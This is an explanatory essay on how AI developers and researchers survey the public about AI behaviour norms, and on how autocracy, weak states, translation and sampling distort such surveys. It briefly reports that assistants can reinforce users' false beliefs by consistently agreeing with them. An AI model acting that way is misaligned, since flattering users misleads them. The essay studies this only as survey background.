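# Asking the public how AI should behave in societies with different institutions

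## What is the public being asked, and what would count as a reliable answer?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about politics, medicine, law and religion for people in many countries. The companies that build them decide what the assistants should refuse, how they should treat disputed subjects and whose instructions they should follow. Each decision sets an AI behaviour norm, a rule or default for what an AI system should do in a type of situation. At first, developers set these norms themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked members of the public what the norms should be, and researchers have asked people in many countries similar questions.

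Asking the public how AI should behave is a form of elicitation, which means any organised way of getting people to state or show their views, whether by survey, ranking task, interview or group deliberation. The result is usually a figure, such as the percentage of people in a country who favour a norm. Whether the figure is trustworthy depends on who answered, whether they felt free to answer, how they understood the question and what they had been able to learn beforehand.

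A good test case is the norm that an AI assistant should give a critical account of the sitting government's record when a user asks for one. A Dane takes no risk in telling a pollster that she agrees with it, but in China the same answer may be risky because it comes close to a remark about the government.

### How a norm reaches a model

A language model first learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, which leaves open what it should refuse or how it should handle politics. Developers shape this behaviour afterwards, often with human ratings. A rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for any reply. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Bradley-Terry model as one of the ideas behind many of these schemes. In that model, the probability that a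 rater prefers reply A to reply B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Further training pushes the language model towards replies with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Raters' preferences can teach a model a norm that nobody wrote down or voted for. If most raters prefer a bland summary of a government's record to a critical one, the model learns to be bland.

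The other route is through a behaviour document, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues worked with Constitutional AI, an extension of learning from human feedback that trains a model to follow written principles. A model compares replies using those principles, which replaces much of the work of human raters. Adding a sentence to the document can therefore change behaviour without new human ratings.

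Behaviour documents contain norms of different strength. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on a model can override a hard rule. Most hard rules are prohibitions, for example on conduct that would break the law or could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm. A default applies until someone asks for something else. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.

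The word "should" in a survey question does not capture this difference. A respondent who agrees with the test norm may want the assistant to criticise governments on request, whatever the app's maker prefers. Or she may only think it a sensible default, which a local business could switch off to avoid trouble with a ministry. In a country that punishes criticism of its leaders, the norm might even conflict with a hard rule against breaking the law, depending on whose law the developer applies.

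A model may also not behave as its guiding document says, so even a sound answer from the public may not immediately or fully affect what users see. OpenAI aims to write its Model Spec up to about three months ahead of how its models behave, and it concedes that the models do not yet fully match the text. Training can lag behind a revision or teach the wrong habit by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. Huang and colleagues trained a model on rules from members of the public, but had no direct measure of how consistent its behaviour was with the public's preferences.

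### Preference, agreement and endorsement

Researchers collect different things when they ask the public how AI should behave, and often call all of them "values". One of these is a preference, which is what a person chooses or ranks higher when asked. For example, she might choose between two replies to a question about how the government has handled the economy. This has the advantage that she is judging something in front of her, but her choice doesn't show her reasons. She may have liked the criticism, the shorter sentences, or a statistic she recognised, so a researcher needs many such pairs before inferring any norm from them.

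Asking people whether they agree with a stated rule is more direct. Participants in the study by Huang and colleagues could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about AI behaviour, such as that an AI "should protect free speech and not engage in censorship". They could see the norm but not its consequences. Someone may sincerely agree that an assistant should give critical accounts of governments, then just as sincerely mark down the first one she reads because it concerns the party she votes for.

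Endorsement requires more, because it means accepting a norm after understanding it, its alternatives and its consequences. To endorse the test norm, a respondent would need to have seen an example of a critical account and to know that the assistant could instead refuse, or list policies without judging them. It would also help to know whether her government might block an assistant that complied.

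The difference matters because theories of democracy disagree about which of these a public process should collect. Huang and colleagues describe two schools. Social choice theory concentrates on adding up preferences fairly. Deliberative theory, which arose partly in reaction, puts discussion first so that people weigh arguments before they decide. A deliberative theorist therefore wants something closer to endorsement than the set of pairwise choices that may satisfy a social choice theorist.

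A survey can therefore be reliable only for a stated target. Huang and colleagues call a public's preferences for AI behaviour a latent and probably contested construct, meaning that nobody can observe them directly and people can reasonably disagree about how to define "public" or "preference". An answer is reliable if the recorded figure is close to the share of a named population that holds the view, and the researcher has said whether "holds" means prefers, agrees or endorses.

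### Nonliberal institutions and weak ones

Nonliberal institutions are political arrangements that do not protect free expression, independent media and open opposition. Political scientists have no single list of countries with such institutions, but two annual ratings come close to one.

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project gathers ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort the world's countries into four types.

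| Regime type | Defining features | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic democratic freedoms absent | 35 | 28% | China |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little free expression, free association or electoral fairness | 57 | 46% | Singapore |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage, expression and association | 56 | 19% | Timor-Leste |
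| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Denmark |

By this count, 74 per cent of the world's people, about 6 billion, live under autocracy. Any survey meant to represent humanity must therefore draw most of its answers from people in those countries.

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, uses a different scale. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) awards up to 4 points on each of 25 indicators and converts the totals for political rights and civil liberties into a status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 per cent of people live in countries rated Free. The two ratings broadly agree but differ on particular countries. Nord and colleagues classify India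 as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House gives it 62 points out of 100 and rates it Partly Free.

The boundaries between regime types are imprecise. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but allow that measurement error could put the number anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue that the cut-off points are arbitrary because the underlying scores are continuous, and that two countries with the same label may have little in common. For someone planning a survey, the state of free expression in a country is more informative than its label. V-Dem's ratings show media self-censorship worsening over the past decade in 39 countries, including democracies such as the United Kingdom and the United States. Self-censorship by journalists is different from caution among survey respondents, but it is a reason not to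 assume that respondents are candid wherever elections are free.

Weak institutions are a separate problem. Public bodies may be unable to apply rules predictably or perform basic functions, whether or not the country is democratic. The World Bank's governance indicators, which summarise surveys and expert assessments for more than 200 economies, rate how democratic a country is separately from how well its institutions work. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines "Voice and Accountability" by whether people can take part in choosing their government, get information and rely on a robust media. "Government Effectiveness" covers public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of a government's decisions.

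Singapore's institutions are nonliberal but not weak. V-Dem's data classify it as an electoral autocracy, yet the Lowy Institute's *Government effectiveness* (2025), which reproduces World Bank data for 2023, places it at the 100th percentile. Timor-Leste is the reverse case. V-Dem's data classify it as an electoral democracy and Freedom House rates it Free, but the World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* lists it under "institutional and social fragility". Many countries have institutions that are both nonliberal and weak. Eritrea, for example, is a closed autocracy and appears in the same fragility column as Timor-Leste. The World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) explains that separate lists for violence and institutional fragility replaced the combined list in July 2026.

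The two conditions should create different problems for a pollster. In a place like Singapore, a polling firm can expect good population records and working telephones, but it has to worry about whether people will speak freely. In a place like Timor-Leste, people may talk readily, but the records are out of date and some villages are hard to reach. People in a weak state can also be afraid to answer. Freedom House points out that insurgents and other armed groups, like states, restrict people's rights, and a government that cannot police a district cannot protect the people who answer questions there.

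### Four ways the figure can go wrong

In an imaginary country, exactly 60 per cent of adults think an AI assistant should give a critical account of the government's record when asked. The numbers that follow are invented to show the size and direction of the errors.

Selection error occurs when the people who answer differ from the population they are meant to represent. Suppose half of adults live in cities, where support is 80 per cent, and half live in the countryside, where it is 40 per cent. An online panel that draws nine-tenths of its members from cities will record 76 per cent support instead of the true 60, even if everyone answers honestly.

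Concealment can distort the result even when the sample is perfect. If one supporter in three says no because they are unsure who will see the answers, recorded support drops from 60 to 40 per cent. Political scientists call this preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because of perceived pressure or danger. The test norm encourages this because agreeing with it suggests that the government has something to be criticised for. Agreeing that assistants should use emojis does not suggest that.

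The wording of the question also matters. Suppose two neighbouring countries hold the same views, but in one of them a translator renders "critical" with a word closer to "hostile". A quarter of the supporters there, who wanted a frank assessment and not an attack, now say no, and the survey records 45 per cent. The other country has a better translation and records 60. The published comparison shows a gap of 15 points between two publics that agree. The 45 per cent is a fair answer to the question people heard, and it misleads only when compared with the 60.

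These errors can offset one another, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the method was sound. In the city-heavy panel, 76 per cent hold the view. If one supporter in five hides it, the poll reports 61 per cent, which is almost exactly right even though both the sample and the answers are biased. If the pollster then corrects the sample but does nothing about the fear, the figure falls to 48 per cent and becomes less accurate.

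In all of these cases the 60 per cent exists, and a better survey could in principle recover it. Controlled information is different because it changes the 60 per cent itself. Suppose state television has for years reported only the government's successes. Some viewers cannot think what a critical account would contain and see no need for one. With open media, support might have been 80 per cent, or it might have been lower, if censorship has made other people want criticism they would not otherwise have wanted. A census with complete secrecy and flawless translation would still find 60 per cent, and it would be correct, because that is what people in this country think. Better survey technique can only correct errors in recording people's views, and here there are none. A researcher could give people the missing information and ask again, but their answers would then express new views rather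 than measure the old ones more accurately.

Whether this is an error is disputed. Every public forms its views from partial information, and philosophers have long argued over adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options. The answer depends largely on what the elicitation was meant to measure. If it was meant to measure agreement, the 60 per cent figure is accurate. Endorsement requires that people understand the alternatives and the consequences, and a government that controls the news can keep them from learning about either. A developer could therefore publish an accurate figure for agreement from such a country and have almost no evidence that anyone there endorses the norm.

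## How have AI developers and researchers asked the public so far?

Between 2023 and 2025, developers and researchers consulted the public about AI in four large exercises. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public participation in technology, had Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. OpenAI had people in 19 countries rank a model's replies. The Collective Intelligence Project also surveyed a worldwide sample every two months, and Anthropic used an AI to interview roughly 81,000 of its users. Only the votes and the rankings led to new wording in a document describing how a model should behave.

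### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues hired a survey company, PureSpectrum, which recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's records did not allow matching by race. The team accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The team found that people in pilots without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

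Those who passed saw a web page that asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and explained that AI researchers would train a chatbot on the result. The page used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The team supplied 21 statements to begin with, seven of which came from the constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, it made participants cast 30 votes before adding anything. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.)

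The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements itself, using criteria it had set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas that a constitution could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues admit that some of these decisions were judgment calls. Those calls mattered little in the United States, but in a country where an organiser needs official permission to run a survey, a moderator who can discard three in four statements as irrelevant or offensive could remove every criticism of the government.

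Polis places participants with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters. It does this because ranking statements by total agreement alone could let a large group outvote a small one on everything. The Americans fell into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

Each statement then gets a group-aware consensus score. For every group, Polis estimates the probability that a member votes "agree", and it multiplies these estimates together:

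score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total number of votes stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If a group has only two voters and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1. With hundreds of votes, the additions make almost no difference.

Suppose 80 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.56. A statement with 95 and 30 per cent agreement scores only about 0.29. Given the sizes of the American groups, overall agreement with the two statements would be similar, at about 76 and 72 per cent, but multiplication penalises strong dissent in any one group.

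Huang and colleagues built the public constitution from the highest-scoring statements, stopping at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which requires 85 per cent support in each group if both agree equally. The median score was 0.70, so Americans agreed on a good deal. "AI should not give advice" failed because too few people supported it. Two other statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the groups disagreed about them. The public constitution therefore leaves open which should take priority.

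This scoring method could work badly under nonliberal institutions. Only agreement counts, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". If 90 per cent of each group want an AI assistant to give a critical account of the government's record on request, and all of them vote that way, the score is 0.81. If a third of the supporters in one group pass because they don't know who will see their votes, the score falls to 0.54 and the norm misses the cut-off. Polis also cannot protect a minority whose members hide their dissent by voting like everyone else, because it identifies groups from their votes.

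Next, researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished document had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, on presenting all sides of a question and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities.

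Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the new text by training two models that differed only in their constitution. The "public" and "standard" models did about equally well on a broad test of knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of an established test, with an especially large improvement for disability. People who chatted with both models rated them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings were 22 Elo points apart, which means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53 per cent of comparisons. The team treated this gap as only just statistically significant in its conference paper, but had reported no significant difference in an earlier blog post.

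Americans had asked for objectivity, and the model trained on their principles declined to give political opinions more often than the standard model did. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were also less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, by 2 to 3 points. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, whereas the standard model refused to answer. A public that votes for objectivity may therefore get an assistant that corrects conspiracy theories but avoids judging a president. Participants had not voted on that combination, and they did not discuss the principles with one another, unlike people in the deliberative forums that Stanford University and Meta have run.

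The training may also have weakened the public's influence. The team trained both models on the same prompts, which Huang and colleagues now think was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have applied to few of those prompts. The team also didn't ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left that to the model.

The project had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later said it had added one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

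### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI asked people to judge replies instead of rules. In early 2025 it ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says they led to some changes to its behaviour document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller attempt with another group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They all had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

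Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts, chosen because people might reasonably want different replies. One was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and another was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants ranked four model-written replies to each prompt and gave their reasons. Most of the replies were written to represent different opinions about the ideal answer. Participants also rated criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

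OpenAI then gave its Model Spec to its GPT-5 Thinking model and instructed the model to rank the same replies according to it. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

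The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of replies, a ranker that ordered them at random would score 50 per cent. The ranker was also trained on data about human preferences, so that training, rather than the Spec, may explain why it agrees with people. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that another model could interpret the same sentence differently. The average is also a poor guide to particular subjects. Political content, which includes a norm about giving critical accounts of governments, is one of the areas where participants and the ranker disagreed most.

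OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the wording, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported it. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the answers of a much larger crowd this way.

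OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording of one of the changes OpenAI adopted, on political content for a broad audience. OpenAI did not adopt a proposal on tailored political content, and according to LLMBase it deferred one on erotica. OpenAI was less willing to change hard rules, so the public had more influence over defaults.

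OpenAI has a reasonable argument for filtering the proposals. It says that its reviewers considered the risk of mass manipulation, which participants could not see when they judged replies one prompt at a time. Someone who compares two persuasive leaflets, for example, is not thinking about what would happen if a campaign sent a different leaflet to each of a million voters. The drawback is that the company had the final say on the subjects where participants most often disagreed with its document. If that is the right arrangement, the study is closer to a consultation than to a vote.

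OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals. It concedes that it may have misinterpreted them, and that checking this would require asking people about each proposed rule and its effects on the model. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research. Like the Polis score, this focus favours norms that are already uncontroversial.

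OpenAI's researchers later went back to many of the same people, but for a different purpose. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' criteria into scores for new replies and tested whether people preferred the replies with higher scores. Of the 982 raters, 685 came from the original study and 297 were new recruits from 31 countries. When raters compared two replies, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about three pairs in four. A crowd's average is easier to predict than any one member's choice because members disagree.

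*CoVal* also shows how a summary can remove those disagreements. For the question about polygyny, participants' criteria included pointing out patriarchal power, leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and explaining the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues reduced such lists to a few highly rated criteria that a single reply could satisfy. Here they kept a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but dropped the Islamic context. They warn that these short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among participants. An average of only about 17 people contributed to each prompt. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment.

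### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* presents the 2025 results of Global Dialogues, a survey that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Every other month the organisers ask what they call a representative sample of the globe about a particular topic, although an online survey misses people without internet access. Participants give their opinions and reasons through an AI-supported interface.

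The sample is better suited to worldwide figures than to national ones. If the organisers had spread 6,000 people evenly over 70 countries, each country would have had about 86 for the whole year. Even a random sample of 86 people has a margin of error of nearly 11 percentage points.

Most of the published findings concern how people use AI and whether they trust it. Two-thirds use it for emotional support at least once a month. While 55 per cent trust AI chatbots, only about 34 per cent trust the companies that make them. When Anthropic asked Americans a narrower question in a separate survey, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

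A few of the questions are closer to AI behaviour norms. In the section on children, 73 per cent supported actively discouraging attachment to AI. To turn that into a norm, a developer would still have to decide how an assistant can tell that a user is a child and what "discouraging" means in practice. An assistant might refuse to act as a friend, or it might play along and occasionally remind the child that it is a machine.

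The best-known result may be that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In a related question, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. These figures are hard to interpret across political systems. A Dane is comparing a chatbot with politicians she helped to choose and can criticise freely. Someone in a closed autocracy may have had no real choice of representative, and if she says she prefers the chatbot, she is also criticising the authorities. If people in such countries overstate their trust in officials, the true worldwide figure is higher than 58 per cent. Others may think they have no elected representatives, and it isn't clear what their answers mean.

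The Collective Intelligence Project has made the data public and intends the results for policymakers and developers, drawing general lessons from them instead of drafting rules for a model. The organisers argue, for example, that an assistant can reinforce false beliefs without producing false information, by consistently agreeing with the user. In the survey, 44.5 per cent of people reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8 per cent less certain. A developer might respond with a norm that assistants should challenge users more often, but the survey figures do not measure whether users would want that.

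### Anthropic's interviews with its users

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages.

The AI interviewer asked all participants the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against this vision or their values. Participants knew before they agreed that Anthropic would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Claude sorted the interviews into categories and picked out representative quotations, and a small team at Anthropic analysed the answers.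 Anthropic has used the same tool for other studies, including one on how scientists and creative workers use AI.

The main advantage of this method is that the interviewer can follow up on an answer. Many people began by asking for help with their work. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about spending time with their families or having a life outside work. A multiple-choice survey would probably have recorded only a wish to be more productive.

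The largest group, 19 per cent, wanted AI to handle routine tasks so that they could concentrate on more valuable work. Another 14 per cent hoped for personal growth or better well-being. The most common worry was unreliability, which 27 per cent mentioned. Jobs and the economy were a worry for 22 per cent, as was loss of human autonomy. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the interviews and found that people in jobs more exposed to AI were more concerned about displacement.

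These hopes and worries give developers little guidance on what an assistant should do in a particular situation. About 12 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI is too restricted, and 11 per cent that it is too agreeable or encourages delusions. A developer could accept both complaints and still not know which refusals to drop, or when to contradict a user. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The follow-up it describes is mostly more research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time, and it announces no change to Claude's constitution.

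The sample is also not representative, despite the number of interviews. Everyone in it already used Claude, and Anthropic thinks its users are probably more enthusiastic about new technology than other people. Nearly half of the participants lived in North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000), while only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Respondents in autocracies

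Collective Constitutional AI recruited only in the United States. OpenAI's participants included residents of India, an electoral autocracy in V-Dem's data. China, Egypt, Iran, Russia and Syria also appear in OpenAI's demographic lists, but apparently as participants' countries of origin rather than residence. This matters because an Iranian living in Canada may know a lot about censorship and still be able to say what she thinks, though she might worry about relatives at home.

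Anthropic's interviews reached people in autocracies. The study covered 159 countries, far more than the number of democracies, and Anthropic quotes entrepreneurs in two autocracies, Uganda and Uzbekistan. Global Dialogues should have reached such people too if its sample resembles the world's population, most of which lives under autocracy. Global Dialogues' headline figures combine any answers from people in autocracies with those from people in democracies.

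None of the four published accounts describes a test of whether people hid their real views. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues collected no names, and Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the interviews. These precautions may encourage people to be candid, but they don't show whether anyone held back. To find out, an organiser could ask similar groups the same question with different degrees of secrecy and compare the answers.

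A test would have helped with Anthropic's regional results, for example. In Central Asia, 17 per cent of respondents voiced no concerns about AI, compared with 8 per cent in North America. Anthropic suggests several reasons, including that its users in poorer countries are early adopters and that AI has not yet affected many jobs there. It does not mention caution, although some of the concerns it recorded, such as mass surveillance and authoritarian control, would be risky to raise in some countries. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because people also tended to voice fewer concerns in Latin America, where most people live in democracies.

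Fear also may not explain every low figure. Surveillance and privacy worried 17 per cent of respondents in Western Europe but only 7 per cent in East Asia. The East Asian respondents whom Anthropic quotes by country in its report live in Japan and South Korea, both democracies. They may worry about other things, such as losing the ability to think for themselves, which was a more common concern in East Asia.

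| Exercise | Method | Sample | Countries and languages | Use made of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Voting on short statements, with the option to add more | 1,002 adults familiar with generative AI | United States; English | Principles for an experimental model; one principle later added to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | Ranking four replies to each prompt and giving reasons | About 1,000 people who could read English | 19 countries; replies in English, reasons in participants' own languages | Some changes to the Model Spec; others deferred or rejected |
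| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Repeated online survey that also collects reasons | More than 6,000 people over seven rounds | 70 countries | Public index and open dataset for policymakers and developers |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Interviews by an AI system | 80,508 Claude users | 159 countries; 70 languages | General guidance for building Claude, and further research |

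## Whose answers are collected, and by whom?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project all collected their answers online, which excludes anyone without internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2024, compared with 93 per cent in high-income countries.

Language also excludes people. OpenAI's participants had to read English, but schools in Mozambique, for example, teach mainly in Portuguese, and even Portuguese was the first language of only about one in six Mozambicans at the 2017 census. A Mozambican who is online and reads English has probably had far more schooling than most Mozambicans, so her views on AI are weak evidence of theirs.

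### Why quotas do not repair a sample

Organisers often try to correct a lopsided sample with quotas. They decide in advance how many men, women, younger and older people they need, and turn people away once a category is full. The sample then matches the country on age and gender, but it can still differ from the country in every other way.

In the imaginary country described earlier, 60 per cent of people support critical accounts of the government, but an online panel drawn mostly from cities recorded 76 per cent. Quotas for age and gender would not correct this error if views there depend on where people live and not on age or gender.

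A pollster who knows where the panel members live can give each rural answer more weight. This produces the correct 60 per cent if the rural members think like their neighbours, but the rural members all have internet access and chose to sign up for surveys. If 70 per cent of them support the norm, compared with 40 per cent of all rural people, the weighted figure is 75 per cent, which is still 15 points too high.

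Online samples in China contain too many young, urban and educated people, and often too many Communist Party members, according to Truex (2025) in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*. It isn't obvious which way this biases answers to political questions, because better-educated Chinese people tend to favour more open institutions, while Party members may be more inclined to defend the current ones. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample.

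### Sampling where the state is weak

Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public attitudes across Africa, interviews people at home, which reaches those who are offline. It picks areas at random, then households within them, and interviews 1,200 to 2,400 adults in each country.

A survey team has to know roughly how many people live in each area to sample areas fairly, and it usually gets this from a census. The Democratic Republic of Congo held a census in 1984 and had not held another 40 years later. If a town has tripled in size since the last count and the rest of the country has not grown, the town will get only about a third of the interviews it should. Satellite positioning can help, because interviewers can start from points on a map instead of an official list of households. Truex describes researchers in China who used it in the 2000s to find people ordinary sampling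 missed.

Some of the selected places may be too dangerous to visit. If the team substitutes a safer village nearby, the number of interviews stays the same, so the published table shows no gap, but the sample loses people who live among insurgents or bandits. Those people may have unusual views on whether an assistant should criticise the government or explain how to treat a gunshot wound.

Telephone surveys keep interviewers out of danger, but dialing random numbers does not give every adult an equal chance of being selected. Several people may share one phone, and one person may own several SIM cards. In a household with a single phone, the husband may take the call or listen while his wife answers the questions.

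### Who respondents think is asking

Even a well-drawn sample can mislead if respondents think the interviewer works for the state. Afrobarometer's interviewers introduce themselves as independent and ask at the end who the respondent thinks sent them. In *The autocratic trust bias*, Tannenberg (2017) used this question to compare more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. Despite the introduction, 53 per cent thought the government was behind the survey, 32 per cent thought it was independent, and 15 per cent did not know.

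This suspicion is about as common in democracies as in autocracies. In the 2012 data, 46 to 47 per cent of respondents suspected the government in both Cape Verde, the most democratic country in the sample, and Sudan, the most autocratic. But suspicious people answer differently under the two kinds of government. In Guinea, 56 per cent of those who suspected the government said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31 per cent of those who did not. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

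Tannenberg found the same pattern for other political questions. In more autocratic countries, people who suspected the government was behind the survey reported more trust in the ruling party, saw less corruption in the president's office and were less likely to call democracy preferable. The effect was smaller for questions about the police. In most survey rounds, suspicion had no effect on trust in neighbours or relatives, which suggests that suspicious respondents are not just more trusting in general. The gap can also open quickly. In Kenya, it was insignificant in 2003 and 2005 but reached 12 points after the political violence of 2007 and 2008. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) extended the analysis to more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries and again found the bias only in the more autocratic ones.

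The main weakness of this research is that suspicion was not randomly assigned. People who think the government sent the interviewer may differ in other ways from those who do not, and may really trust the president more. Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2019), in *‘Fear of the State’ in governance surveys?*, argue that such differences explain the gap in their answers. Using more than 20 questions on democracy, trust and corruption from eight African countries, they compared suspicious respondents with otherwise similar people who were not suspicious and found no systematic bias.

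Calvo and colleagues then compared Afrobarometer's results with surveys by national statistics offices in the same countries. People interviewed by the state's staff did not give systematically more positive answers. This is a stronger test because both surveys selected households at random and respondents did not choose who interviewed them. But it may understate the effect of sponsorship, since many Afrobarometer respondents also think they are talking to the state. They add that their result applies only to surveys with similar precautions, such as specially trained interviewers and independent steering committees.

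The two sides disagree about how common the bias is. A finding of no systematic bias across eight countries doesn't rule out a large bias in one of them. Fear of speaking freely is still widespread. Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026) reports that most people felt completely free to say what they think in only 13 of 38 countries.

An AI developer could add the same closing question to its own surveys at almost no cost. It might get some answers that Afrobarometer rarely gets. A respondent who knows that an American company is asking may worry about how her government views foreign organisations, or may praise the company's product because she hopes to keep using it.

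### Permission to ask

In countries with nonliberal institutions, the state may decide who can run surveys and what they can ask. Since 2004, Chinese rules have required foreign organisations to use a licensed Chinese agency, and social surveys with foreign links need official approval. A foreign developer who wanted to ask Chinese adults whether an assistant should criticise the government would need that government's approval to ask the question. If officials removed it but approved questions about politeness, readers of the published results might conclude that Chinese people care about manners and have no opinion on political criticism.

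Political control can also damage the sample. The large face-to-face surveys of the 2000s, which Truex regards as a golden age, often involved Chinese and foreign universities and needed substantial government support for their questionnaires. International collaboration of this kind has since become harder. Many scholars now use online panels instead, which have the gaps described above.

In 2016 Russia's justice ministry added the Levada Center, the country's best-known independent pollster, to its register of "foreign agents", a term that many Russians associate with spying. Levada still publishes polls, but the label may discourage people from talking to it, including loyal citizens who want nothing to do with a foreign agent. Levada's founders had worked at VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, and left in 2003 after the state took control of its board.

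As VCIOM's owner, the state can discreetly influence which questions the pollster asks and which results it publishes, though this doesn't mean that VCIOM makes up its numbers. Comparing its results with those of an independent pollster is useful because a large gap on the same question would be a warning. The comparison is no longer possible if the state closes the independent pollster.

### People who decline

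Refusals cause selection error when they are related to the opinion the survey measures. Suppose again that 60 per cent of people support the critical-account norm. If 20 per cent of supporters and 30 per cent of everyone else agree to take part, the sample will be evenly split and support will appear to be 50 per cent. This error can occur even when everyone answers honestly and the sample matches the census on age, gender and region.

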